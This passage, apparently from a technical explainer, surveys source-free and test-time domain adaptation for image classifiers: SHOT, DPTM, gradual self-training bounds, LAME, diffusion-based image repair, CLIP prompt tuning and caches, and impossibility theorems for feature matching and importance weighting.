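The diversity term discourages assigning every image to the same class, which plain entropy minimization allows. For the confident "bus" and the confident "truck" in the earlier MEMO example, the first two terms add up to 0.10 − 0.69, or −0.59. If both predictions were "bus", the sum would be 0, a worse loss. MEMO's loss is instead lower when the predictions agree, because they come from copies of a single image, while SHOT's come from different images.

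To make pseudo-labels, SHOT first computes a center for each class by averaging all target features, weighted by the predicted probability of that class. It labels each image with the class of the nearest center, recomputes the centers from these labels, and assigns the labels once more. Suppose an image of the second class gets the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Lowering the entropy of this prediction would push it toward the first class. But if the image's features lie among those of other images of the second class, the nearest center gives it the correct label.

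The next table shows how much each part contributes, in accuracy on Office-Home with a ResNet-50 and on VisDA with a ResNet-101.

| Training signal | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Low entropy only | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Low entropy and diversity | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Ordinary pseudo-labels only | 64.1% | 76.6% |
| Cluster labels only | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| All three terms (SHOT) | 71.8% | 82.9% |

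On Office-Home, minimizing entropy alone gave lower accuracy than no adaptation, and adding the diversity term raised accuracy by 15 points. Some classes can lose accuracy even when the average improves. On VisDA, accuracy rose from 8.0% to 58.2% for trucks but fell from 67.6% to 57.3% for cars.

SHOT also beat the best earlier methods, which used the source data and reached 67.6% on Office-Home and 76.4% on VisDA. But the Office-Home comparison favors SHOT, because Liang, Hu and Feng trained their source model with several refinements. That model got 60.2% before any adaptation, while the published baseline for the other methods is 46.1%, so SHOT gained 11.6 points and the best earlier method gained 21.5. SHOT's advantage on VisDA is more convincing, because it started below the published baseline of 52.4% and still finished first.

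The diversity term is largest when all classes are equally common. Even if pneumonia makes up 5% of the target images, the term pulls the average prediction toward an even split, and the other terms must counteract this.

### Redrawing the uncertain images

SHOT trains on a pseudo-label for every image, including those that the network can hardly classify. DPTM, introduced in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), changes those images instead of guessing their labels. It uses a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps.

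1. The network predicts a class for each target image. Images with low entropy keep their pseudo-labels.
2. Each remaining image gets a new class, whatever it shows, so that all classes are equally common among these images.
3. The diffusion model redraws the image as a member of its new class in the style of the target domain.
4. The network trains on both sets of images, and the procedure starts again with the improved network.

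A clip art mug that the classifier is uncertain about might become a clip art bicycle labeled "bicycle". To keep the style, the diffusion model starts from the coarse structure of the original image, such as its overall colors, and replaces the fine detail with noise. At each step, it strengthens the features of the new class and adds back some of the original's style.

Huang and colleagues report the largest gains where the domains are very different. On the Office-Home task from ordinary photographs to clip art, DPTM beat the best earlier source-free method by 18.6 points. On two difficult tasks in the small Office dataset, the margins were 9.3 and 8.2 points. Part of this advantage probably comes from the diffusion model's own training images, which most of the competing methods could not use. DPTM is source-free in that it doesn't need the original training set, but it brings in a lot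 of outside knowledge about what objects look like.

### Many small shifts instead of one large one

Retraining on pseudo-labels makes a model worse if most of them are wrong, but the labels can stay correct when the shift is gradual. In the earlier example, a network scored the two classes 2 and −2 in clear weather, and fog that added 2.5 to every score made it label every image A. If the fog instead thickens in five steps of 0.5, the scores after the first step are 2.5 and −1.5, and every label is still correct. Retraining on those labels can move the boundary back to the middle, which returns the scores to 2 and −2 before the next step. If this happens at each step, the network still classifies every image correctly after all five.

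Kumar and colleagues call this gradual self-training. In one experiment, the task was to classify the gender of American high school seniors from their portraits. The source domain was 2,000 portraits from 1905 to 1935, and the target domain was 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. The 14,000 portraits from the years between had no labels. A network trained on the old portraits correctly classified 98% of other portraits from the same years but only about 75% of the later ones. In another experiment, the source domain was handwritten digits rotated by up to 5 degrees, and the target domain was digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

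| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the target images only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled images at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The third and fourth methods used the same unlabeled images, but only the fourth used their order, so most of the gain on the digits comes from the order.

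Their theorem covers two classes whose proportions stay the same and linear classifiers with weights of length at most R. Such a classifier can keep a margin of 1/R, which is a distance between the boundary and the data. The ramp loss L is 0 for a point on the correct side beyond the margin, 1 for a point on the wrong side, and in between for a point inside the margin. Let ρ be the largest distance that any point has to move to turn the old domain into the new one, class by class. If ρ is less than the margin, then with probability at least 1 − δ

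L(new classifier, new domain) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × L(old classifier, old domain) + α + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ))) / √n

Here α is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier achieves on the new domain, B bounds the magnitude of the data, and n is the number of unlabeled examples.

The main factor, 2/(1 − ρR), comes from two steps in the proof. First, a shift of ρ changes a classifier's output by at most ρR, so a point that ends up on the wrong side must already have had a loss of at least 1 − ρR. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most L/(1 − ρR). Second, the factor of 2 arises because each wrong label can distort the comparison between classifiers in two ways, making the new classifier look better than it is and the best one look worse.

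The errors can multiply from step to step. If the shift is half the margin, ρR is 0.5 and the factor is 4. After T steps with unlimited data, the bound is 4^(T+1) times the original loss. For an original loss of 0.001, that is 0.26 after three steps and more than 1, and so useless, after four. Kumar and colleagues constructed a sequence of domains on which the loss itself at least doubles every two steps, up to a half, even with unlimited unlabeled data, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof. They also showed that repeated self-training can raise the loss without any shift, though only linearly. If the classes are perfectly separable and the data unlimited, gradual self-training makes no errors, while a classifier without adaptation can end up wrong on every example.

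The theory also requires hard labels and regularization, meaning limits on the network that keep it from fitting its labels too freely. An unregularized model can fit its own labels perfectly without changing any prediction. On the rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with both hard labels and regularization, compared with 44.1% with soft labels and 45.8% without regularization. When the data was increased to 20,000 images per step, accuracy was still only 55.1% without regularization, compared with 87.4% with it.

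Gradual shifts help only if individual images change gradually. Kumar and colleagues tried intermediate domains that mixed unrotated digits with a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The mixture changed slowly, but the rotation still jumped by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, about the same as self-training on the target directly.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that grows much more slowly with the number of steps:

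ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the source error, Δ the average distance between neighboring domains, and n the number of examples in each. O omits constants, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. The errors now add up instead of multiplying. TΔ is the length of the path from source to target, so the intermediate domains should keep it short. For example, rotating digits directly from 0 to 60 degrees is better than rotating them to 90 degrees and then back to 60. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) recommends building artificial intermediate domains close to the shortest path. The other terms imply an optimal number of steps, because each extra domain adds both data and a new sampling error. Experiments on four datasets, including the portraits and rotated digits, also found an optimal number.

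This bound doesn't show that gradual self-training is better than leaving the classifier unadapted. Its proof uses a lemma that any single classifier's error differs between two domains by at most a constant times the distance between them. Applied directly to the source and the target, the lemma bounds the unadapted classifier's error by ε₀ plus a constant times that distance, which is at most TΔ. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues is looser over many steps, but it covers cases where the unadapted classifier fails completely and the retrained one does not.

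### How well it works across models and shifts

Rusak and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using networks that varied widely in size and training history. They chose the learning rate and the number of passes on the corruptions set aside for tuning, and kept those settings for the other large image sets. In most of their experiments they updated only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers, as Tent does, but trained on pseudo-labels with the tolerant loss. The next table gives the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C.

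| Network | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6% | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7% | 51.8% | 40.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2, pretrained on 300 million images | 28.3% | – | 22.0% |

In the third row, self-training lowered the error by almost 11 points where recomputing the statistics had not helped, which is evidence against the view that better pretraining makes adaptation unnecessary. Self-training also improved networks that domain-adversarial training had already adapted to the target, and it cut the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 54.1%.

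The choice of loss made less difference. For the ResNet-50, entropy minimization with carefully chosen settings had an error of 51.6%, compared with 53.5% for the original Tent and 50.5% for pseudo-labels with the tolerant loss. On small images, entropy minimization was slightly better. Updating all the weights of a ResNet-50 gave an error of 51.5% on the tuning corruptions, compared with 48.9% for updating the scales and shifts. Updating all the weights worked better for a vision transformer that adapted with its own pretraining objective, a kind of soft pseudo-labeling. Its error fell from 62.3% to 51.8% with small updates and to 43.5% when all the weights changed.

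Self-training does not help with every shift. Rusak and colleagues built ImageNet-D from the DomainNet images whose classes also occur in ImageNet. The EfficientNet's error on clip art fell from 45.0% to 37.9%, but its error on infographics rose from 77.9% to 94.3%. They suspect that most pseudo-labels for infographics were too poor to learn from. High starting error can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50's error on clip art fell from 76.0% to 63.6%. That result also shows that the condition in Wei and colleagues' theorem, that fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong, is sufficient but not necessary. On WILDS, self-training helped with tissue slides from a new hospital but not on two tasks whose test sets mixed several domains.

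Even successful adaptation had drawbacks. After the ResNet-50 had adapted to the heaviest corruptions, its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 74.2% to 69.8% on average, even though Rusak and colleagues had restored the correct normalization statistics. Training for too many passes made the network collapse. Its confidence also became less reliable, as the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.9% to 18.7% under the heaviest corruptions. A developer who wants to correct the adapted network's class proportions with EM would first have to recalibrate it, which usually requires labels.

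## The case for leaving the weights unchanged

Self-training improved a ResNet-50 on corrupted images but made it worse on clean ones, and too many passes made it collapse. A network whose weights stay fixed can't degrade in either way. A developer can test it once, and the results remain valid for similar inputs. It also gives the same answer to the same input, whatever other users submit. If two clinics send the same X-ray an hour apart to a diagnostic service that runs Tent, they may get different answers because of the X-rays other clinics sent in between. A doctor who questions an answer may then be unable to reproduce it.

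Failures of adaptation can also go unnoticed. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, minimized entropy on images sorted by class, at three learning rates. The model was collapsing at two of the three rates, but the entropy curves gave no usable sign of this, and it could be detected only with the true labels. Periodically resetting the model to its original weights limits the damage, but between resets its answers still depend on earlier inputs.

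Several methods try to get the benefit of adaptation without changing the weights. They rescale the outputs for new class proportions, correct the predictions of a batch, repair the input image, or change the text prompt of a vision-language model.

### Making similar inputs agree

Boudiaf and colleagues' method, LAME (Laplacian adjusted maximum-likelihood estimation), moves the predictions in a batch toward agreement wherever the network's features are similar. Let qᵢ be the network's class probabilities for input i, zᵢ the corrected probabilities, and wᵢⱼ the similarity between the features of inputs i and j. LAME minimizes

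Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of inputs. KL(z ‖ q) = Σₖ zₖ log(zₖ/qₖ) is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ, so it keeps the corrected predictions near the original ones. The product zᵢ · zⱼ is largest when both inputs give all their probability to the same class. LAME starts from the network's predictions and repeats the update

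zᵢₖ ← qᵢₖ exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ), rescaled to add up to one

until the values settle. Suppose that a batch contains three similar images with a similarity of 1 between each pair. The network gives two of them a 0.9 probability of "bus" and the third only 0.4. The first update multiplies the third image's odds of "bus" by exp(1.8 − 0.2), or about 5, which raises its probability to 0.77. After a few more updates it settles at about 0.82.

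To compare LAME with methods that update the network, Boudiaf and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and 12 validation scenarios to choose one group of settings for each method. They then used the same settings for other networks and seven test scenarios, three of which were streams of related images, such as video frames. The next table gives the average accuracy with batches of 16.

| Method | Original ResNet-50 | Another release of ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
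|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.1% | 53.4% | 67.7% |
| Tent | 49.7% | 28.5% | 54.0% |
| SHOT without cluster labels | 52.1% | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 52.2% | 45.5% | 69.9% |
| LAME | 55.7% | 57.7% | 71.2% |

Tent lost 21 points when the only change was a different release of the same architecture, while LAME gained about 4 points on each network. LAME also took about half the time and memory of Tent, because it computes no gradients and needs no second pass through the network. Batches of 16 put Tent at a disadvantage because they give noisy normalization statistics, but a user who can't tune for each network faces the same difficulty.

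LAME's gains come almost entirely from streams with uneven or clustered classes. On streams of related images it gained 6.7 points on average, but on shuffled streams with balanced classes it gave no gain and sometimes lost about half a point. Neighboring video frames mostly show the same object, so agreement among them corrects occasional mistakes. In a shuffled batch of 16 images from 1,000 classes, few images share a class. LAME's prediction for each image also depends on the rest of the batch, although nothing carries over to the next batch.

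LAME can't correct mistakes that similar images share. In the earlier example, strong fog made the network label every image A. All the neighbors of a B image are then also labeled A, so LAME would increase confidence in the wrong label.

### Repairing the image

A noisy photograph can also be cleaned before it reaches the network. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), which uses a diffusion model trained only on source images.

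1. Add random noise ε to the image x₀, giving √a x₀ + √(1 − a) ε. The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps. It has learned only from source images, so the result tends to resemble them.
3. At each step, adjust the image so that a coarse, low-resolution version of it stays close to the same version of the original. This preserves the shapes.
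4. Classify both the original and the redrawn image, and choose the class with the highest average probability.

Too little noise leaves the corruption in place, and too much erases the object. The adjustment in step 3 allows more noise without losing the object. The next table gives the accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity for methods that treat each image separately.

| Network | No adaptation | MEMO | DDA |
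|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 24.7% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 29.5% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 37.8% | 44.2% |

DDA's results don't depend on batch size or the order of images. When Gao and colleagues mixed all the corruptions together, recomputing the ResNet-50's normalization statistics gave only 10.3% accuracy. Tent, which updates the weights, fell to 3% or less on all three networks when images came one at a time or sorted by class. But it beat DDA on the two newer networks when the mixed corruptions came in shuffled batches of 64, with 44.1% on Swin-T and 51.9% on ConvNeXt-T.

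DDA is also slow. It took 13.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for MEMO on the same hardware, and each new image takes as long as the last. A faster sampling method cut the time to 2.4 seconds but also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 27.0%.

DDA repairs some corruptions badly, including fog. Without the averaging in step 4, accuracy dropped sharply on fog and low contrast. Step 3 is probably part of the reason, since it preserves the coarse structure of the image, which fog changes. On a second set of corruptions, chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, DDA helped the ResNet-50 but slightly hurt Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. Gao and colleagues also warn that the diffusion model may remove sensitive attributes of an image because of biases in its training data.

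### Prompts and caches in vision-language models

CLIP and similar models have one encoder for images and another for text. They classify an image by comparing its features with those of sentences such as "a photo of a bus", so the wording of the sentence, called the prompt, affects the answer. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu et al., 2022) introduces TPT, which represents the prompt as vectors that a gradient step can change. TPT makes 64 altered views of an image and, like MEMO, lowers the entropy of the average prediction, but it averages only the most confident predictions. The encoders stay fixed, and the adjusted prompt is used only for that image. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an average gain of 3.6 points.

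Other methods need no gradients. ZERO takes a vote among the model's confident predictions on altered views of the test image. TDA caches features from earlier test images, some with confident predictions and some with uncertain ones, and adjusts a new image's scores according to its similarity to them. BoostAdapter combines a cache with altered views, and ECALP links test images and prompts in a graph and spreads labels along it.

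In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran 15 such methods under the same conditions. The next table gives results for CLIP with a ResNet-50. The calibration error is measured on the ten specialized datasets, which include flowers, aircraft and satellite images.

| Method | Ten specialized datasets | ImageNet and four variants | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8% | 44.2% | 5.7% |
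| TPT | 57.8% | 47.2% | 11.3% |
| ZERO | 55.8% | 47.5% | – |
| TDA | 58.1% | 45.8% | 9.2% |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 48.1% | 17.3% |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 46.1% | 32.2% |

Later methods improved little on TPT, and all those whose calibration error was measured made CLIP's confidence less reliable. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) states that caches generally adapt better than prompts. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, this was true on the specialized datasets, but TPT, a prompt method, beat TDA, a cache method, on the ImageNet sets.

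The main argument for fixed weights is that each prediction is independent of earlier inputs, and a cache removes that independence. When Sheng and colleagues mixed deliberately altered images into a stream of satellite photographs, TDA's accuracy on the unaltered ones fell from 33.3% to 23.1%, the same accuracy as without a cache. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that wrong or missing entries weaken caches, and replaces the stored images with one running summary per class. Summaries can also go wrong, as with DPE, which updates class summaries during the stream. The average accuracy of a CLIP model hardened against attacks fell from 36.2% to 18.2% with DPE, although the encoders never changed.

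### The gradient step in prompt tuning

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, split the TPT procedure into stages and measured the effect of each while holding the others fixed. On ImageNet-A, selecting the confident views added 18.94 points of accuracy, and the method of combining them added 2.13. The gradient step lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, so they conclude that developers can remove it and avoid most of the computation.

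Their explanation starts from the gradient of the entropy of the average prediction p̄ over N views. For view j and class k it is

−(1/N) Σ_c pⱼₖ pⱼ_c log(p̄ₖ / p̄_c)

The product pⱼₖ pⱼ_c is large only if the view is undecided between two classes. It is 0.24 for a view with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and about 0.02 for one with 0.98 and 0.02. TPT keeps the confident views, which contribute least to the update. The measurement is stronger evidence than this formula, because the optimizer uses little more than the gradient's sign. Sukumar and Thayasiyam did not run the methods' published code, and their result doesn't apply to updates on whole batches, such as Tent's.

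Confidence is also a poor guide to which views are right. Between 49% and 73% of the errors occurred on images where at least one view had the correct answer. On these images, a correct view was more confident than a wrong one only about half the time, no better than chance. Choosing views by entropy gave the correct answer on 20% of them, compared with 17% for choosing at random and 84% for choosing with the true labels. Choosing views by both entropy and how much of the image they contain raised average accuracy by about one point over entropy alone. Sukumar and Thayasiyam can't explain this gain, and it largely disappeared when they used a better confidence score.

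### How much room better models leave

Choosing a better network can help more than adapting a weaker one, as the tests of feature matching showed. In Gao and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-T classified 39.3% of the heavily corrupted images correctly without adaptation, while ResNet-50, which is about the same size, reached 29.7% with DDA. ConvNeXt and Swin also use layer normalization, so their predictions don't depend on the other images in the batch.

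Adaptation also helps less when a model has already been trained on labeled data before deployment. Sheng and colleagues adapted a CLIP model whose prompt had already been tuned on labeled ImageNet images with CoOp. TPT then added 0.9 points on the specialized datasets, compared with 2.0 for the original CLIP. On SigLIP, a newer vision-language model, most single-image methods did worse than no adaptation on those datasets. ZERO still helped on the ImageNet sets, raising SigLIP's average from 69.0% to 73.5%.

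Strong pretraining doesn't always remove the need for adaptation. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) trained the pretrained model SigLIP2 further on unlabeled images from the task. On pictures from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, this raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 11.3 to 16.9. Using information already recorded with the images raised it to 21.4. These gains came from changing the weights, though the changes were made before deployment.

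### The answer from advocates of weight updates

Choosing among views can't remove a corruption that affects all of them, since every crop of a noisy photograph is noisy. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, tested CLIP on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. CLIP got 24.5% right without adaptation, 24.9% with TPT and 25.2% with Tent. On the noise corruptions alone, TPT lowered accuracy from 11.9% to 9.4%. Their own method updates the scales and shifts of the normalization layers and reached 34.9% overall and 24.6% on noise. It minimizes

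(average entropy of the predictions) + λ KL(p̄ ‖ π)

where p̄ is the average prediction of the batch and π is an estimate of the class proportions from the first few batches. The second term has a purpose similar to SHOT's diversity term, but it doesn't assume that all classes are equally common.

The method gained between 8 and 13 points on all seven vision-language models that Kang and Guo tried. EVA-CLIP, the most accurate before adaptation, gained the most, going from 37.0% to 50.4%. As in Rusak and colleagues' tests, a strong starting model still left room for adaptation. But Kang and Guo's tests also give reasons for caution. With its published settings, Tent cut the accuracy of a ConvNeXt version of CLIP from 27.2% to 12.3%. In the main experiments, Kang and Guo reset the model whenever the corruption changed, and a deployed system may be unable to detect such changes. Their method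 also needs a buffer of past images when classes arrive in clusters, the setting where LAME works best.

Cleaning the image and updating the weights can also work together. *Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to bring images closer to the source domain and updated the classifier on pseudo-labels that combined several predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, this beat the best image-only method by 18 points on average and the best earlier method of any kind by 1.7. Most of the gain over image repair alone therefore seems to come from updating the weights, at least on small images with artificial corruptions.

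## Can unlabeled data show which correction is right?

Suppose every ripe fruit in a set of labeled photographs is large and red, and every unripe one is small and green. The unlabeled target photographs show only large green fruit and small red fruit. A rule based on color and a rule based on size both fit the labeled photographs perfectly, but they disagree about every target photograph. The data are the same whichever rule is true, so an adaptation method returns the same classifier in both cases. If that classifier labels 70% of the target fruit correctly under one rule, it labels only 30% correctly under the other, so no method can guarantee an error below 50%.

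Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, used an equivalent example with points in a square to show that feature matching can't determine which correction is right either. If half the fruit in each domain is red and half is large, a feature that records only color has the same distribution in both domains, and so does a feature that records only size. Each also classifies the source photographs without error. Both features therefore satisfy the training objective equally well, although one gives a target error of 0% and the other 100%.

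A person would choose color, but that choice relies on knowledge about fruit that isn't in the photographs. Johansson and colleagues compare domain adaptation to causal inference, which also depends on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that researchers often make:

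- covariate shift
- a small distance d between the unlabeled inputs of the two domains, as in the upper bound for feature matching
- a small λ, so that some classifier in the set H does well on both domains

A small d and a small λ together are enough for adaptation to succeed. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift can't replace either one. In each case, they constructed a source distribution and an unlabeled target distribution. With these distributions, for any method and any amount of data, some labeling of the target inputs satisfies the assumptions but gives the method an error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least 50%. The proofs require only mild conditions on H, which linear classifiers meet.

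An example with 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points that alternate along a line illustrates their proof that λ matters. All the source points have the label 0, and H consists of thresholds, which assign 1 to every point below some value. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so d is only 0.002. No point occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. If they are all 0, λ is 0. If they are all 1, λ is almost 1. A method gets the same data in both cases, so its target errors in the two cases add up to 100%.

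An example with the target points in a small region at the end of the line shows that d matters. The source points are labeled 1 along the first 97% of the line, 0 along the next 2% and 1 along the last 1%, and the target points lie between the source points in that last 1%. A threshold at 97% labels every target point 0 and has a source error of 1%. A threshold at the end of the line labels every target point 1 and has a source error of 2%. So λ is at most 2% whether the true target labels are all 0 or all 1, and the data can't show which.

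These labelings are chosen to be as bad as possible for the method. Some assign different labels to neighboring points, which is rare in practice because similar inputs usually belong to the same class. The fruit example also satisfies covariate shift, but it doesn't rely on such artificial labelings.

Covariate shift is a weak assumption for photographs because the same photograph almost never occurs twice, so nearly any target labels are compatible with it. It becomes useful if every kind of target input also has some minimum probability in the source domain. These two conditions identify the right classifier given unlimited data, but may not be enough when data is limited. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found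 settings in which most of those examples can be unlabeled target inputs, so unlabeled data provably helps in some cases.

### Perfect matching with the classes swapped

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that matching can make a solvable problem unsolvable. In its example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that assigns 1 to everything between −½ and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain.

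Now take the feature map

g(x) = x + 1 for source inputs, g(x) = x − 1 for target inputs

Both domains end up spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the match is perfect. But the source label is now 1 above ½, and the target label is 1 below ½. The source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, and their labels are 1 and 0. Whatever a classifier predicts at 0.8 is wrong in exactly one domain, and the same holds at every other value, so

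εₛ(h) + εₜ(h) = 1

for every classifier h on these features. A source error of 2% means a target error of 98%, and further training on the source data makes the target error worse.

The map raised λ from 0 to 1. Another map, x + 1 for source inputs and 2 − x for target inputs, matches the domains just as well and gives no errors in either. Covariate shift held for the original inputs but not for the features. Johansson and colleagues point out that it generally carries over only if the map is invertible, so that no two inputs get the same features.

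### The lower bound from class proportions

Feature matching also fails when the class proportions differ, as the earlier example of two hospitals showed. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. They measure distances with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), m = (p + q)/2

where H is the entropy, here with logarithms to base 2, so that D lies between 0 and 1. Let d_Y be the square root of D for the true class proportions of the two domains, and d_Z the same for their features. If d_Y is at least d_Z, every classifier on these features satisfies

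εₛ + εₜ ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The predicted labels come from the features, so the distance between the predicted label proportions in the two domains is at most d_Z. Within each domain, the distance between the predicted and true proportions is at most the square root of the error. Together these give d_Y ≤ d_Z + √εₛ + √εₜ, and the bound follows. Making the features more similar lowers d_Z, which raises the smallest possible joint error.

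For the two hospitals with 10% and 40% pneumonia, D is 0.811 − ½(0.469 + 0.971), or 0.091, and d_Y is 0.30. With perfectly matched features, the two errors add up to at least 4.6%. The actual minimum is higher, because the errors of any classifier that flags the same share of patients at both hospitals add up to at least 30%. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a perfect source classifier on matched features, the target error is at least the difference in class proportions.

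Equal class proportions don't make matching safe. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, each class makes up half of each domain, so the lower bound is 0, but the source and target errors still add up to 1.

The bound may also be weak in practice, because trained networks rarely match the features perfectly. Shen and colleagues measured a 13.6% error in telling domains apart by DANN's features, which implies a d_Z of at least 0.65. This is well above the 0.30 in the hospital example, so the bound would not apply to that example with a d_Z this large.

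Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give the theory some support. They trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to the difference in class proportions, but the features may also have lost information about the digits or swapped some classes.

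### Weighted matching, connected clusters and coverage

One response is to match the target features to a reweighted source domain. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues estimate the weights with the confusion matrix, as BBSE does, and update them during training. They assume generalized label shift, meaning that each class has the same feature distribution in both domains even if the images look different. Across 100 tasks with artificially changed class proportions, weighting improved DANN by 6.55% on average and CDAN by 2.25%. CDAN aligns products of features and predicted probabilities, and it also needs the weights because the lower bound applies to these products too.

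Weighted matching doesn't guarantee that each class is matched to the same class in the other domain. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that this holds if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, both estimated weights are correctly 1 and the weighted match is perfect, but the two classes swap regions between domains.

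Wu and colleagues propose a looser kind of matching. Target features may be up to 1 + β times as common as source features at any point, so the source must cover the target but needn't have the same proportions. For the two hospitals, pneumonia is four times as common at the target, so β has to be 3. They then assume that target inputs connect to source inputs of the same class through chains of similar inputs, which resembles the expansion condition for self-training. Their example is a source domain of small and medium cats and dogs and a target domain of medium and large ones. A large dog resembles a slightly smaller dog, and so on down to the medium dogs in the source data. If the features change only gradually from one input to the next and keep cats and dogs well apart, they can't place large dogs among the cats. Their bound on the target error is

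εₜ ≤ (1 + β)εₛ + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃

Here δ₁ is the share of target features that break the ratio limit, δ₂ is the share of source inputs outside the well-separated groups, and δ₃ is the share of target inputs without a connecting chain. If β = 3, the source error, δ₁ and δ₂ are each 1%, and δ₃ is 5%, then the target error is at most 4% + 3% + 8% + 5% = 20%. The developer can estimate every term except δ₃, which depends on the target labels. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, no chain crosses the gap between 0 and 1, so δ₃ is 100%.

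Importance weighting keeps the original inputs and gives each source example the weight pₜ(x)/pₛ(x). Under covariate shift, the weighted source error is an unbiased estimate of the target error if the source covers the target. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) note that images and text probably violate this coverage condition, in which case the weights can grow without limit. They expect learned features to satisfy the condition better, but covariate shift can fail to hold for those features. Johansson and colleagues' bound on the target error includes a term for the information the features lose, and no one can measure that term without target labels.

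Importance weighting can also make a good classifier useless. Ben-David and colleagues give two examples with the same data except for the target labels. In both, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have the label 1, except between 0.85 and 0.95, where they have the label 0. Target inputs lie between 0.95 and 1. The best threshold on the source data is 0.85, so it labels every target input 0. Weighting counts only the source inputs above 0.95, which all have the label 1, so the new classifier labels every target input 1. In the first example, covariate shift holds, and weighting reduces the target error from 100% to 0%. In the second, the labels have changed and all the target inputs belong to class 0, so weighting raises the error from 0% to 100%.

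### What unlabeled data can rule out

Unlabeled data can't refute covariate shift, because any set of target inputs could have labels that follow the source labeling rule, but it can sometimes refute label shift. Garg and colleagues show that under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes. Suppose a classifier gives low, medium and high scores to 70%, 20% and 10% of healthy patients, and to 10%, 20% and 70% of sick ones. Any mixture of the two groups has 20% medium scores. If 35% of target patients get a medium score, the inputs in at least one class have changed, which rules out label shift. A share of exactly 20% is consistent with label shift but doesn't prove it, since other changes could give the same scores.

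The table lists the main assumption behind each approach and how far the data can test it.

| Approach | What it assumes | Can unlabeled data refute it? | What a small labeled target sample adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | The same features mean the same label, and class proportions are unchanged | No | Reveals swapped classes and new proportions |
| Weighted matching | Each class has the same features in both domains | Sometimes, if the target is not a mixture of source classes | Reveals swapped classes |
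| Correcting class proportions | Each class looks the same in both domains | Sometimes, by the same test | Checks sensitivity and specificity |
| Importance weighting | Covariate shift, and the source covers the target | Only the coverage | Checks labels where the weights are large |
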